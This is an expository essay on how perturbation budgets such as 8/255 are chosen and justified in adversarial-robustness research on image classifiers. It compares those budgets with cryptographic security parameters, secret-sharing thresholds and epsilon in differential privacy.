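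Cheng and colleagues reported 93.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 58.6% under PGD for the best earlier model. These figures need checking against stronger attacks, since even the record-setting network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained four years later scored only 73.7% under AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues note that networks trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against Carlini and Wagner's attack, though their own network still scored 71% against that attack.

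*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the images in each training batch by the network's confidence and sets each image's perturbation budget according to its rank, instead of using 8/255 for all of them. An image's budget can therefore change depending on the other images in its batch.

All these budgets depend on the network's abilities, which may not match how much the image can change before its label does. A clear image of a cat gets a small budget if the network is bad at recognising it. A budget that is too large is a worse error, because a network that overlooks a real change of label counts as having resisted the attack. In the two-pixel example, the classifier that looks only at the left pixel would let A's budget grow to 0.4, four times the change that alters A's label.

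*Instance adaptive adversarial training* reports that images with small budgets looked ambiguous and often turned into another class at 16 levels, while images with large budgets looked clear and kept their class. This suggests that the two limits are related, but the researchers judged the images by eye and did not test other people.

### Tying the budget to the true class

Chowdhury and Urner instead define robustness by the true classes. For each image, they find the largest ball around it in which the most accurate possible classifier gives the same answer. A network counts as robust on the image only if it gives the correct answer throughout that ball. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has a similar aim, to make the robust region around each point as large as possible without losing accuracy.

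Such a definition sets the right budget for every image, but computing it requires already having the ideal classifier. Chowdhury and Urner point out that their measure is therefore not technically a valid loss function, because it depends on more than the network, the image and the label. As a substitute, they set each image's budget to a constant c times its distance from the nearest image in the dataset with a different label. If c is at most one half, balls around images with different labels cannot overlap. They then add random points from each ball to the training data, with the original image's label. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided every input has one definite label. Their experiments use synthetic data.

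The substitute has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' argument when applied to photographs. If c is one half, the CIFAR-10 training images closest to another class get a budget of 27 levels, and the average image gets about 61. Sharif and colleagues found that at about 25 levels, one attack made people misname most CIFAR-10 objects. A smaller c would avoid many of these label changes, but choosing it raises the same question as choosing ε.

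### Why researchers kept a single number

Per-image budgets have mainly changed how researchers train networks. The teams that developed the three methods all went back to fixed budgets such as 8/255 for testing. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), from a neighbouring field, still describes treating all images the same as the traditional approach and per-image budgets as an alternative.

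Methods that set a budget for each image have shown modest or uncertain gains when tested at a fixed budget, and such a test can even count against them. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 network with instance-adaptive training scored 67.4% on unaltered images, compared with 57.3% for one trained at a fixed 16/255. It also did better under targeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255. At 16/255, though, it scored 27.9% against 40.4%, so a benchmark at that budget would rank it lower.

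Training that network also took longer, at 94 hours on 128 GPUs, while Xie and colleagues needed about 52 hours on the same number for their larger baseline network. Choosing the budgets required as many as two ten-step attacks on top of the 30-step attack used for training. The method of Cheng and colleagues avoids this extra computation, but the question of how to test the result remains.

Testing with per-image budgets would require a single list of budgets shared by all networks. If the budgets were instead derived from each network, a weak network would get an easy test. Leaderboards that rank networks by a single score avoid this problem by using the same ε for every image. A fair list would have to come from human judgements, and even with only four sizes of change for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, several people would have to label each of 40,000 altered pictures.

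## What a claim at a fixed budget asserts and leaves out

Because every image gets the same ε, researchers can describe a CIFAR-10 network in a short phrase such as "70% robust accuracy at 8/255". Anyone who reads the phrase as a statement about security accepts three assertions:

- The attacker starts from a picture like those in the test set and changes no value by more than eight levels.
- For 70% of the test pictures, the network gives the original label to every picture in the box around the original.
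- The original label is the right answer everywhere in that box.

| Assertion | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays within the budget | Assumed | Assumed |
| The network keeps its correct answer throughout the box | Tested by attacks, so the true share may be lower | Proven for the pictures counted |
| The right answer is constant in the box | Assumed, and false for some pictures | Assumed, and false for some pictures |

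Researchers who test defences treat the limit on the attacker as a rule. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise anyone who attacks a defence to stay within the limits its designers stated. If the designers claim robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with l-infinity changes below 0.1 may be useful research, but it does not break the defence. Without a stated limit, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The rule makes scores comparable, but testing a network cannot show whether real attackers respect the limit, which requires evidence about the attackers themselves.

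The tests examine how the network behaves inside the box, but the 70% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the result changes, and counting a picture as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under every attack tried.

The 70% is also measured on a sample of pictures. If new pictures come from the same source as the test set, chance alone makes the figure uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. If the attacker chooses the starting picture, the figure gives little assurance, because he can choose one from the other 30%.

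A robustness proof shows that no attack within the budget can succeed, but only on the images it covers. Carlini and colleagues point out that users care about new ones. A user can repeat the calculation on a new photograph to learn whether the network's answer stays the same for every change within the budget. But the photograph has no label, so the calculation cannot show that the answer is right. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, people disagreed with a certified network's labels on most of the digits that a researcher had altered by hand.

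### Just beyond the training budget

Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks at several budgets. Accuracy at budgets below the training budget was at least as high as at the training budget, as it must be. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the budget rose slightly above 0.3. When others later tested networks trained at 0.3 against a budget of 0.4, accuracy was only 7% (Tramèr and colleagues) and 15% (Shaeiri and colleagues).

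The thresholding filters the MNIST network learned would explain such a cliff. If a filter zeroes every pixel below 0.35, noise of 0.3 on the black background never reaches the next layer, but noise of 0.4 can lift every background pixel over the cut-off at once. Training at 0.3 does little to push the cut-off higher.

CIFAR-10 networks decline more gradually. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the networks that Ding and colleagues and Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 8/255 each lost an average of a little over four points of accuracy per extra 1/255. At that rate, a network with 70% accuracy at 8/255 would keep about 66% at 9/255, 53% at 12/255 and 35% at 16/255. This is an extrapolation from much weaker networks, and a better network might lose accuracy faster or more slowly.

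Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. The curve shows whether accuracy falls gradually or sharply beyond a given budget, which the score at a single budget cannot show.

### Changes of other kinds

Sharma and Chen tested the robust MNIST network with an attack that ignores the l-infinity limit. It looks for the change δ that minimises

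$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here f is a penalty that shrinks as the network's output shifts toward the wrong answer, up to a chosen margin, and c and β are constants. The l1 norm, written with a subscript 1, is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The squared l2 term is almost zero for a tiny change, so minimizing it alone tends to spread the change over many pixels. The l1 term grows at the same rate however small the change, so tiny changes are no longer worth making and the attack concentrates on fewer pixels.

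They built the altered digits using three ordinary networks of the same design, then tested them on the robust one. The table gives results on 1,000 test digits, counting any wrong answer as a successful attack. The perturbation sizes are averages over the successful images.

| Attack | Robust network fooled | Sum of changes (l1) | l2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
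| l1-based, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| l1-based, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |

A budget of 0.3 per pixel permits a total change of 235, summed over all pixels of an MNIST digit. The l1-based attack with a margin of 30 used about a seventh of that, the equivalent of turning 34 pixels from black to white. Thresholding does not stop this attack, because a pixel that has moved by nearly the full range is on the wrong side of almost any cut-off.

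Mądry and colleagues had reported fairly good accuracy for the same network under l2 changes as large as 4.5. Sharma and Chen's 94.5% success rate at an average length of 4.2 suggests that the l2 attack in that earlier test was too weak. But Mądry and colleagues had also warned that changes of about this size could confuse people, and Sharma and Chen judged their images by eye, so some of those successes may be digits whose right answer had changed. Their 39.9% success rate at an average length of 2.6 is less open to this objection.

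*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) lists three changes that expose weaknesses in PGD training on MNIST: adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the digit by 20 degrees before the attack, and flipping five random pixels. It reports that under slightly wider threat models like these, the PGD-trained network did worse than an equivalent undefended one. The thresholding filters may again be the reason, since a network that relies on a black background has trouble when the background turns grey.

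On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues trained a network with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and about 1% as many parameters as Mądry and colleagues' network. It withstood medium and large changes better than the larger network when attacks were limited by the number of pixels changed. Galloway and colleagues argue that a single score rewards overfitting to one threat model, and that accuracy curves for several kinds of attack would make a stronger case for a defence.

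Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went furthest from the original budget. They let the attacker freely change any pixel in an MNIST image that was more than two steps from a bright one, which left the digit itself intact. The robust network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a random line across the digit and used no knowledge of the network, typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

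Gilmer and colleagues note that their repainted digits are so far from the originals, in every norm, that an ε-ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

### Attackers with no reason to keep the change small

These failures matter for security only if someone would make such changes. Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers would, and that the standard rules describe almost none of those attackers. They looked for a real system whose attacker must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but if he can't manage a subtle change, he can use a cruder one.

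A real attacker may not need to keep changes to an image small. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, but his viewers want to see the match and will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer composes his image from scratch, so it has no original to resemble. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Forgers already cash false cheques without fooling any software, and if a cheque looked unaltered but scanned as a larger sum, the bank's staff could more easily spot the error. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes that an attacker trying to get past a copyright filter may also rotate the image or apply some new distortion.

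The standard rules also assume that the attacker starts from a random picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and hopes that the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network of the same design. Ten random pictures would therefore produce at least one error about 74% of the time with the robust network and about 39% of the time with the ordinary one.

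Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, recorded his disagreement with his colleagues on this point. He thought the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other networks. Small gradient-based changes do well on all three. He argued that designers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attack.

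The figures for the CIFAR-10 networks allow a rough estimate of when the robust network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one. The robust network classified 45.8% of the pictures correctly under PGD. If the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust one makes fewer errors only when attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures. This estimate assumes that attackers keep to the eight-level budget, since the robust network's advantage shrinks against other attacks.

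The search for examples was brief, and Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches. People who add noise to their portraits to keep image generators from learning their faces come closer to the standard rules, but they can accept some visible noise, and they choose the picture themselves.

### The ball as a minimum test

Carlini and colleagues concede most of this. They call the threat model of small norm-bounded changes "highly limited" but still think it is worth studying, mainly because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can do more.

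This reasoning holds for an attacker who can edit the image file, because he can produce any image in the box. It is weaker for an attacker who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera, because small changes may be lost in printing and photographing. It also requires the right answer to be the same throughout the box. Where the right answer changes, as it does for most MNIST digits at 0.4 and a small share of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, failing the test is not a weakness.

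A minimum test can show that a network is insecure, but not that it is secure. The reasoning behind such a test also favours small budgets, because every attacker is more likely to be able to make the changes they allow, and those changes are less likely to alter the correct label. It gives no reason to prefer 8/255 to 4/255, or to train for larger budgets when doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

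### The ball as a worst-case probe

A designer who expects no attacker may still want to know how badly a network can fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while an attacker looks for it directly. If a determined search within the budget finds no error, random noise within the same budget is unlikely to cause one.

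When the budget is used to probe for accidental errors, a pass is informative but a failure is hard to interpret. One wrong answer among 10^3780 pictures does not show that ordinary noise would ever produce it, and Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier findings that random changes affect networks less than adversarial ones. The budget covers something like sensor noise but leaves out most of what goes wrong by accident. A self-driving car has to cope with a sign that has blown over or a pedestrian whose shirt has a road sign printed on it, and neither is within eight levels of a normal photograph.

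Carlini and colleagues add that the test measures how far machines are from human ability, since small changes can reduce an accurate network to chance accuracy while hardly affecting people. This comparison doesn't require an attacker, but it does require a human score, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%, not 100%, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### The ball as a toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded problem as an easily evaluated toy problem, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions trained networks directly on the quantity the test measured, and these solutions did not seem to carry over; Sharma and Chen's results were part of the evidence for this.

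The toy problem has also proved hard. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under PGD in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under the stronger AutoAttack in 2024. Much of that gain came from larger networks and more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people by scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data, which is up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. Running that many would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still call robustness to small perturbations an open problem after a decade.

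This record counts against the claim that researchers must solve the toy problem first. The problem is still unsolved, so they could not yet have moved on, and the methods they have found mostly protect against perturbations inside the box used in training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* accepts that simplified problems drive progress, but warns researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one of them.

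Rando and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same slow progress. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on a carefully defined toy problem have little hope with a vaguer one, such as attacks on large language models, where researchers set almost no limit on the attacker and cannot agree on what counts as a harmful answer. They recommend studying formal sub-problems for scientific understanding and realistic attacks for security.

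By 2018, later attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported. This history supports the use of fixed budgets in one respect, because researchers could establish the failures only once both sides had agreed on which changes to allow. Gilmer and colleagues see the same history as a warning. Finding the true worst case is computationally intractable in general, and they expect the cycle of claims and refutations to continue. They would rather test networks on kinds of change held out from training, such as new transformations that preserve a picture's content, though they admit that this is a weaker test of robustness to an intelligent attacker.

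An agreed set of allowed changes makes it possible to refute a robustness claim. The set need not be an l-infinity box, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight levels. A fixed list of rotations and shifts would also work, and a computer can try every entry. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that solving adversarial robustness requires changing the present set so that attacks produce only images that still fit their original labels.

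## Whether epsilon works like a security parameter

Cryptographers also decide in advance what an attacker may do, then try to prove that such an attacker almost never succeeds. Their definitions include a number called the security parameter, which in practice is usually the length of a secret key. A budget such as 8/255 can seem to play the same role, because specialists use both numbers as shorthand for a longer statement about protection.

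### The security parameter

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key of n bits (zeros and ones) has 2^n possible values, and an attacker can always try them all. A scheme that protects many messages with one short key therefore cannot withstand an attacker with unlimited time. Cryptographers instead aim for security against attackers with limited time, and accept a tiny probability that one succeeds by luck. Katz and Lindell's standard textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, gives two ways to make this exact.

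In the concrete approach, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if any attacker who runs for time at most t breaks it with probability at most ε. This ε bounds the attacker's chance of success, not the size of a change to an image. For a good scheme with an n-bit key, an attacker who spends t computer cycles succeeds with probability about t/2^n. When Katz and Lindell wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform 2^60 operations in about a minute and 2^80 in about two years. At that speed, 2^128 operations would take some 540 trillion years, and they suggest 128 bits as a sensible key length.

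The asymptotic way treats security as something that grows with n. The honest parties choose the security parameter n when they create their keys. Everyone's running time, and the attacker's chance of success, then become functions of n. A scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³, has only a negligible chance of success. A function f is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p,

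$$f(n) < \frac{1}{p(n)} \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n$$

The function 2^−n is negligible, unlike 1/n⁵. Suppose an attacker who runs for n³ minutes breaks a scheme with probability 2^40 × 2^−n, where n is the security parameter. At n = 40, the attack takes about six weeks and always succeeds. At n = 50, it takes about three months and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At n = 500, it takes more than 200 years and succeeds with probability 2^−460.

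### How standards bodies set key lengths

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes key lengths for federal agencies. Its *Recommendation for Key Management* defines security strength as a number tied to the work needed to break an algorithm. Breaking an algorithm with X bits of strength takes 2^(X−1) trials on average, because someone trying keys one by one finds the right one about halfway through.

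A long key can still be weak if attackers have a shortcut that is far faster than trying every key. Such shortcuts exist for RSA, a widely used public-key method, so it needs a 3,072-bit key to match a 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher. The dates in the table come from a schedule NIST published in 2005.

| Security strength | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Minimum for federal use |
|---|---|---|---|
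| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | Until the end of 2010 |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 2011 to the end of 2030 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | After 2030 |

NIST changes the lengths when someone breaks an algorithm or when computers become more powerful. It can also change how it expresses security strength. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft revision of the same guidance, Barker and Barker (2025) write that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number for different types of algorithm. They add five categories, each defined by the minimum computing resources an attack must require. For Category 1, an attack must require at least as many resources as searching all the keys of a 128-bit cipher.

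Security parameters in cryptography are also partly conventional. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a current minimum of 112 bits from NIST, 128 from the French and German security agencies, and 256 from the US National Security Agency. Katz and Lindell admit that polynomial time and negligible probability are, to some extent, arbitrary choices. But the agencies set different minimums for the same quantity, the work an attacker must do, so a number can be partly conventional and still measure something.

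### Turning the number up

The comparison below is an inference from these definitions and the results on image budgets, and does not appear in the textbook or the image papers.

In cryptography, the honest parties choose the security parameter, and raising it makes the attacker's task harder. Raising epsilon makes the attacker's task easier, because the attacker can use every image allowed under the smaller budget and many more. Epsilon describes the attacker's power, so raising it is like giving a codebreaker a faster computer.

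The budget used in training is more like a security parameter, since the defender chooses it. In Shaeiri and colleagues' experiments, retraining a CIFAR-10 network at a larger budget made it more accurate against larger attacks but less accurate on unaltered images.

Barker and Barker note that longer keys can take longer to generate, need more memory and bandwidth, and slow down processing. The recipient still recovers the message correctly. In contrast, a network trained at a larger perturbation budget misclassifies more ordinary images, which reduces the accuracy the defender wanted to protect.

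A longer key also adds more work for the attacker than for the honest parties, so faster computers can help the defender. Katz and Lindell illustrate this with an invented scheme in which the honest parties need 10^6 × n² computer cycles, and an attacker who runs for 10^8 × n⁴ cycles succeeds with probability 2^(−n/2). With 2 GHz computers and n = 80, the honest parties need 3.2 seconds, and the attacker needs about three weeks for a 2^−40 chance of success. If everyone switches to 8 GHz computers, the honest parties can double n to 160 and still finish in 3.2 seconds, while the attacker needs more than 13 weeks for a 2^−80 chance.

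Nobody has found a setting that works like a security parameter for image classifiers. A defender can use more computation to train a more robust network, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness by scaling alone is far from practical. An attacker with a faster computer can also run more attack steps against the finished network.

Cryptographic key length is limited only by the resources that longer keys require, but a perturbation budget has a ceiling set by the images themselves. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and on MNIST a budget well below that is enough to change which digit many images show.

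### Failure rates and work

In the textbook's (t, ε) notation, the cryptographer's ε corresponds to the share of images on which an attack succeeds. The textbook gives 2^−60 as an adequate value for ε. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, AutoAttack at 8/255 succeeds on 26.3% of images.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. If an attack has a 2^−60 chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who tries ten random pictures against the CIFAR-10 network has about a 95% chance of causing at least one error. Cryptographers insist on negligible probabilities partly because they stay negligible over any polynomial number of attempts.

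The two probabilities are also taken over different random choices. In cryptography, the random choice is the key, which the attacker does not know and the honest parties can replace if they suspect it has been compromised. In a robustness test, it is the image. An attacker with a copy of the network can try images offline, find one on which the network fails, and use it every time.

A budget doesn't measure an attacker's work either. The box around a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3072 pictures, about as many as there are 12,557-bit keys. If an attacker had to try them one at a time, the network would be safer than any cipher in use. But the attacker can use the network's gradient, which is a much better shortcut than factoring methods are against RSA. Twenty gradient steps per image cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by almost half.

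Robustness papers report the number of attack steps as evidence that the test was thorough, but the definition of robust accuracy places no limit on computation. An image counts as robust only if no change in the box fools the network, however long it would take to find one. In this respect the definition is stricter than the standard cryptographers use for ciphers. It resembles perfect secrecy, an older standard that holds against unlimited computing power. Cryptographers gave up perfect secrecy so that they could use short keys.

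A cryptographic definition specifies separately what counts as a break and what the attacker can do. A perturbation budget affects both. It limits what the attacker can do to the image, and it justifies counting a changed answer as an error, because so small a change cannot alter the correct label. Increasing the budget therefore puts in doubt whether a changed answer is still an error. Giving an attacker more time against a cipher has no such effect, because reading someone else's message is a break however long it takes.

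Attackers step outside cryptographic models too. They steal keys instead of guessing them, and NIST warns that its strength estimates assume rules for making and handling keys that people often don't follow. This partly supports the comparison between epsilon and a security parameter. But stealing a key is a different act from guessing one, and the key's owner can guard against it separately. An attacker who edits an image file can exceed a budget of 8/255 by changing a pixel value by nine levels instead of eight, which is the same kind of act.

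### What Mądry and colleagues compared

Mądry and colleagues drew a comparison with cryptography, but they based it on the attacker's methods, not on the size of the change. To test whether PGD finds nearly the worst image in the box, they started it from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five test images. For each image, the end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers.

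"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that a first-order adversary, an attacker who uses only gradients, will not find images with much higher loss than those found by projected gradient descent (PGD). Its experiments could not rule out isolated images with much higher loss, but suggested that gradient methods would have difficulty finding them. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other first-order attack.

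"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares building the attacker's computational power into the attack model to the polynomially bounded adversary, "a cornerstone of modern cryptography". It limits the attacker to gradient-based methods instead of limiting running time, because researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough. Since nearly everyone in the field solved such problems with gradients, the paper describes this class of attacks as "in some sense, universal" for practice at the time.

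The analogy is therefore between two limits on computation, polynomial time in cryptography and first-order methods in adversarial robustness. The budget appears elsewhere in the argument, in the set S of allowed changes, whose shape the paper justifies by perceptual similarity. Replacing 8/255 with 4/255, or the box with a list of rotations, would not change the comparison with cryptography.

Evidence since 2017 gives their conjecture some support. On the public leaderboard for their MNIST network, nearly four years of attacks lowered the accuracy by only 1.62 points at the same budget. Cryptographers gain confidence in an assumption in a similar way, by publishing it and letting others try to break it.

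Adversarial robustness has no equivalent of a security parameter. In Katz and Lindell's account, honest parties can push an attacker's chance of success towards zero by raising the security parameter n, and each extra bit of key roughly halves that chance. The nearest equivalent in the work of Mądry and colleagues is network size, but making their CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide raised its accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points.

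### The number of cheats a protocol can tolerate

Some cryptographic protocols let a group of people or machines carry out a task together even if some members cheat. The designers state how many cheaters the protocol can tolerate, and that number is closer to a perturbation budget than the security parameter is.

Suppose a company splits the key to its archive among five employees, so that any three can combine their shares to read everything, but two dishonest employees learn nothing, however much computing power they have. The threshold, like a perturbation budget, describes an assumed attacker. A higher threshold allows for a stronger attacker, and the guarantee ends just past the assumed strength, much as the MNIST network's accuracy collapsed just above 0.3.

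Thresholds can also have a proven upper limit. Machines that exchange messages without digital signatures can reliably agree on a value only if fewer than a third of them are compromised. A group of four can tolerate one compromised machine, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

Unlike epsilon, a secret-sharing threshold counts steps that are each hard for an attacker. Corrupting a third employee is another crime with its own cost and risk, and the company can make it harder by giving the shares to people in different countries. The company can therefore choose a threshold by asking how many people an attacker could plausibly bribe. A limit of eight pixel levels can't be chosen this way, because adding a ninth is no harder for an attacker unless someone is looking at the image. The secret-sharing guarantee also holds without exception within its threshold, whereas a robust network fails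 on a good part of its test images within the perturbation budget.

### Epsilon in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. The keeper of the data adds random noise to each result, so that any published result is almost as likely with a given person's record as without it. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and M is the method that produces the result, then for every possible result o

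$$\Pr[M(D) = o] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') = o]$$

Suppose Ann thinks that if she stays out of a health survey, its results have a 1% chance of leading her insurer to raise her premium. If she takes part, the chance is at most about 1.1% when ε is 0.1, and at most 2.7% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the upper limit is 148%, so it doesn't restrict the chance.

In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) liken the ε of differential privacy to the security parameter of a cryptosystem, because it determines whether the protection is strong or meaningless. Unlike a security parameter, though, both this ε and the perturbation budget give less protection as they increase.

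Dwork and colleagues also found that people choose epsilon in much the same ways as 0.3 and 8/255 were chosen. Between July and October 2016 they interviewed 11 people at seven organisations, all those they knew to be using differential privacy. One organisation had a total budget of 0.1, which its representative called "an arbitrary choice". Another was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Some had started from the value in an earlier system, and others had run simulations to find a value that kept the results useful enough for their products. Dwork and colleagues found no consensus, and noted that almost all the organisations had put usefulness ahead of privacy.

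The exception was a team that began with a threat model. It estimated how easily someone could identify a person from repeated reports, chose ε to prevent that, and only then checked accuracy. Accuracy was higher than the team needed, and it was able to collect less data. The papers that introduced the standard image budgets contain no such calculation.

Choosing ε in differential privacy has remained difficult. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues wrote in *Differential Privacy* (2014) that there was still no rigorous method for choosing it, and *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) mentions reports of the same difficulty.

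Even an arbitrary value of the privacy parameter has a definite meaning, because the inequality bounds a quantity that can be defined without human judgement. The bound also holds whatever the attacker knows or later learns. Dwork and colleagues imagine an adversary who has 50 years to find out whether a person's records are in any database, and who may learn everything else about that person and even run clinical trials. If the total ε is small, this adversary still cannot tell whether the records are there.

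In differential privacy, the total matters because privacy losses add up. With an overall budget of 2, the data holder can answer two questions at ε = 1, or one at 1 and two at 0.5, and must then stop answering questions about the dataset. Image perturbation budgets apply to each image separately, so an attacker who submits a thousand images may change every one of them by up to 8/255.

Another difference is that a perturbation budget holds only if the attacker stays within it, whereas in differential privacy the data curator adds the noise, so the bound holds without the attacker's cooperation.

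Even so, the privacy parameter alone does not determine how much protection people get. In Dwork and colleagues' example of a film-recommendation service, applying ε to each film separately can hide any single viewing and still reveal a lasting taste for pornography, whereas applying the same ε to a viewer's whole history would hide that too. Image budgets have a similar problem, since 4/255 allows a far greater total change on a large photograph than on a small one. Large values of the privacy parameter are also hard to compare, because the guarantee no longer hides whether someone is in the data, and the actual harm depends on the system.

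Dwork and colleagues proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their ε and how they apply it. Robustness researchers already publish their budgets routinely, but they usually don't explain why they chose those values.

Proofs and attacks play the same roles in differential privacy and adversarial robustness. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains that a differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on the risk, while a trial attack gives a lower limit. For image classifiers, a certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit. But a differentially private system has its guarantee by design, whereas the best-known robust accuracies come from attacks alone.

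### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Cryptographers usually argue that a scheme is secure by proving a reduction rather than proving security outright. The reduction shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that people have long failed to solve, such as factoring large numbers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives the closest thing to a reduction between perturbation budgets.

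A detector here is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that must always answer and is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images. This holds even though detection looks easier than classification, since a detector can safely refuse any altered image.

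Take a detector that is robust at 8/255 on a picture of a cat, and an attacker who has altered the picture by up to four levels. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within four levels of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search always succeeds, because the original cat picture is within four levels of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. Any picture the search finds is at most four levels from the altered picture, so it is at most eight from the original. Within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label, so the answer is "cat". By the same argument, a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors in a message can correct half as many.

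The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at four levels, one can build a detector that refuses any picture with a differently classified neighbour within four levels. Suppose this detector accepted a picture eight levels from the cat and called it a dog. The classifier would then call every picture within four levels of that one a dog, including a picture halfway to the cat. But the halfway picture is also within four levels of the cat, so the robust classifier must call it a cat. The detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures, however, falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

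Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims for 14 detectors. He compared each detector's claimed accuracy at ε with a leading classifier's accuracy at ε/2. If the detector's claimed accuracy was much higher, its designers had implicitly claimed a breakthrough in classification as well.

| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget | Accuracy implied by its designers' claim | Classifier's budget | Accuracy of a leading classifier |
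|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 10/255 | at least 76% | 5/255 | 30% |

Only the first of these four claims is plausible by this test, which 12 of the 14 detectors failed. Most designers had tested against a few fixed attacks instead of attacks aimed at the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the defences. One MNIST detector was claimed to be robust to l2 changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker with that budget can often swap one digit for another.

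Proven results closely fit the factor of two, with a detector about as accurate as a classifier at half the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier kept 39% accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector kept 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

Unlike the reductions cryptographers need, the one in this theorem is inefficient. The classifier it constructs has to search every picture within four levels, which is not feasible for a real network. Cryptographers need efficient reductions because they reason about attackers with limited time. Tramèr points out that, because his reduction is inefficient, results about computational difficulty do not carry over from classifiers to detectors. The reduction does preserve the amount of training data needed, which matters because a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation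 does.

He also cites proofs that, for some artificial kinds of data, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. In those cases the defender faces the hard computation, whereas a cipher is designed so that the attacker does.

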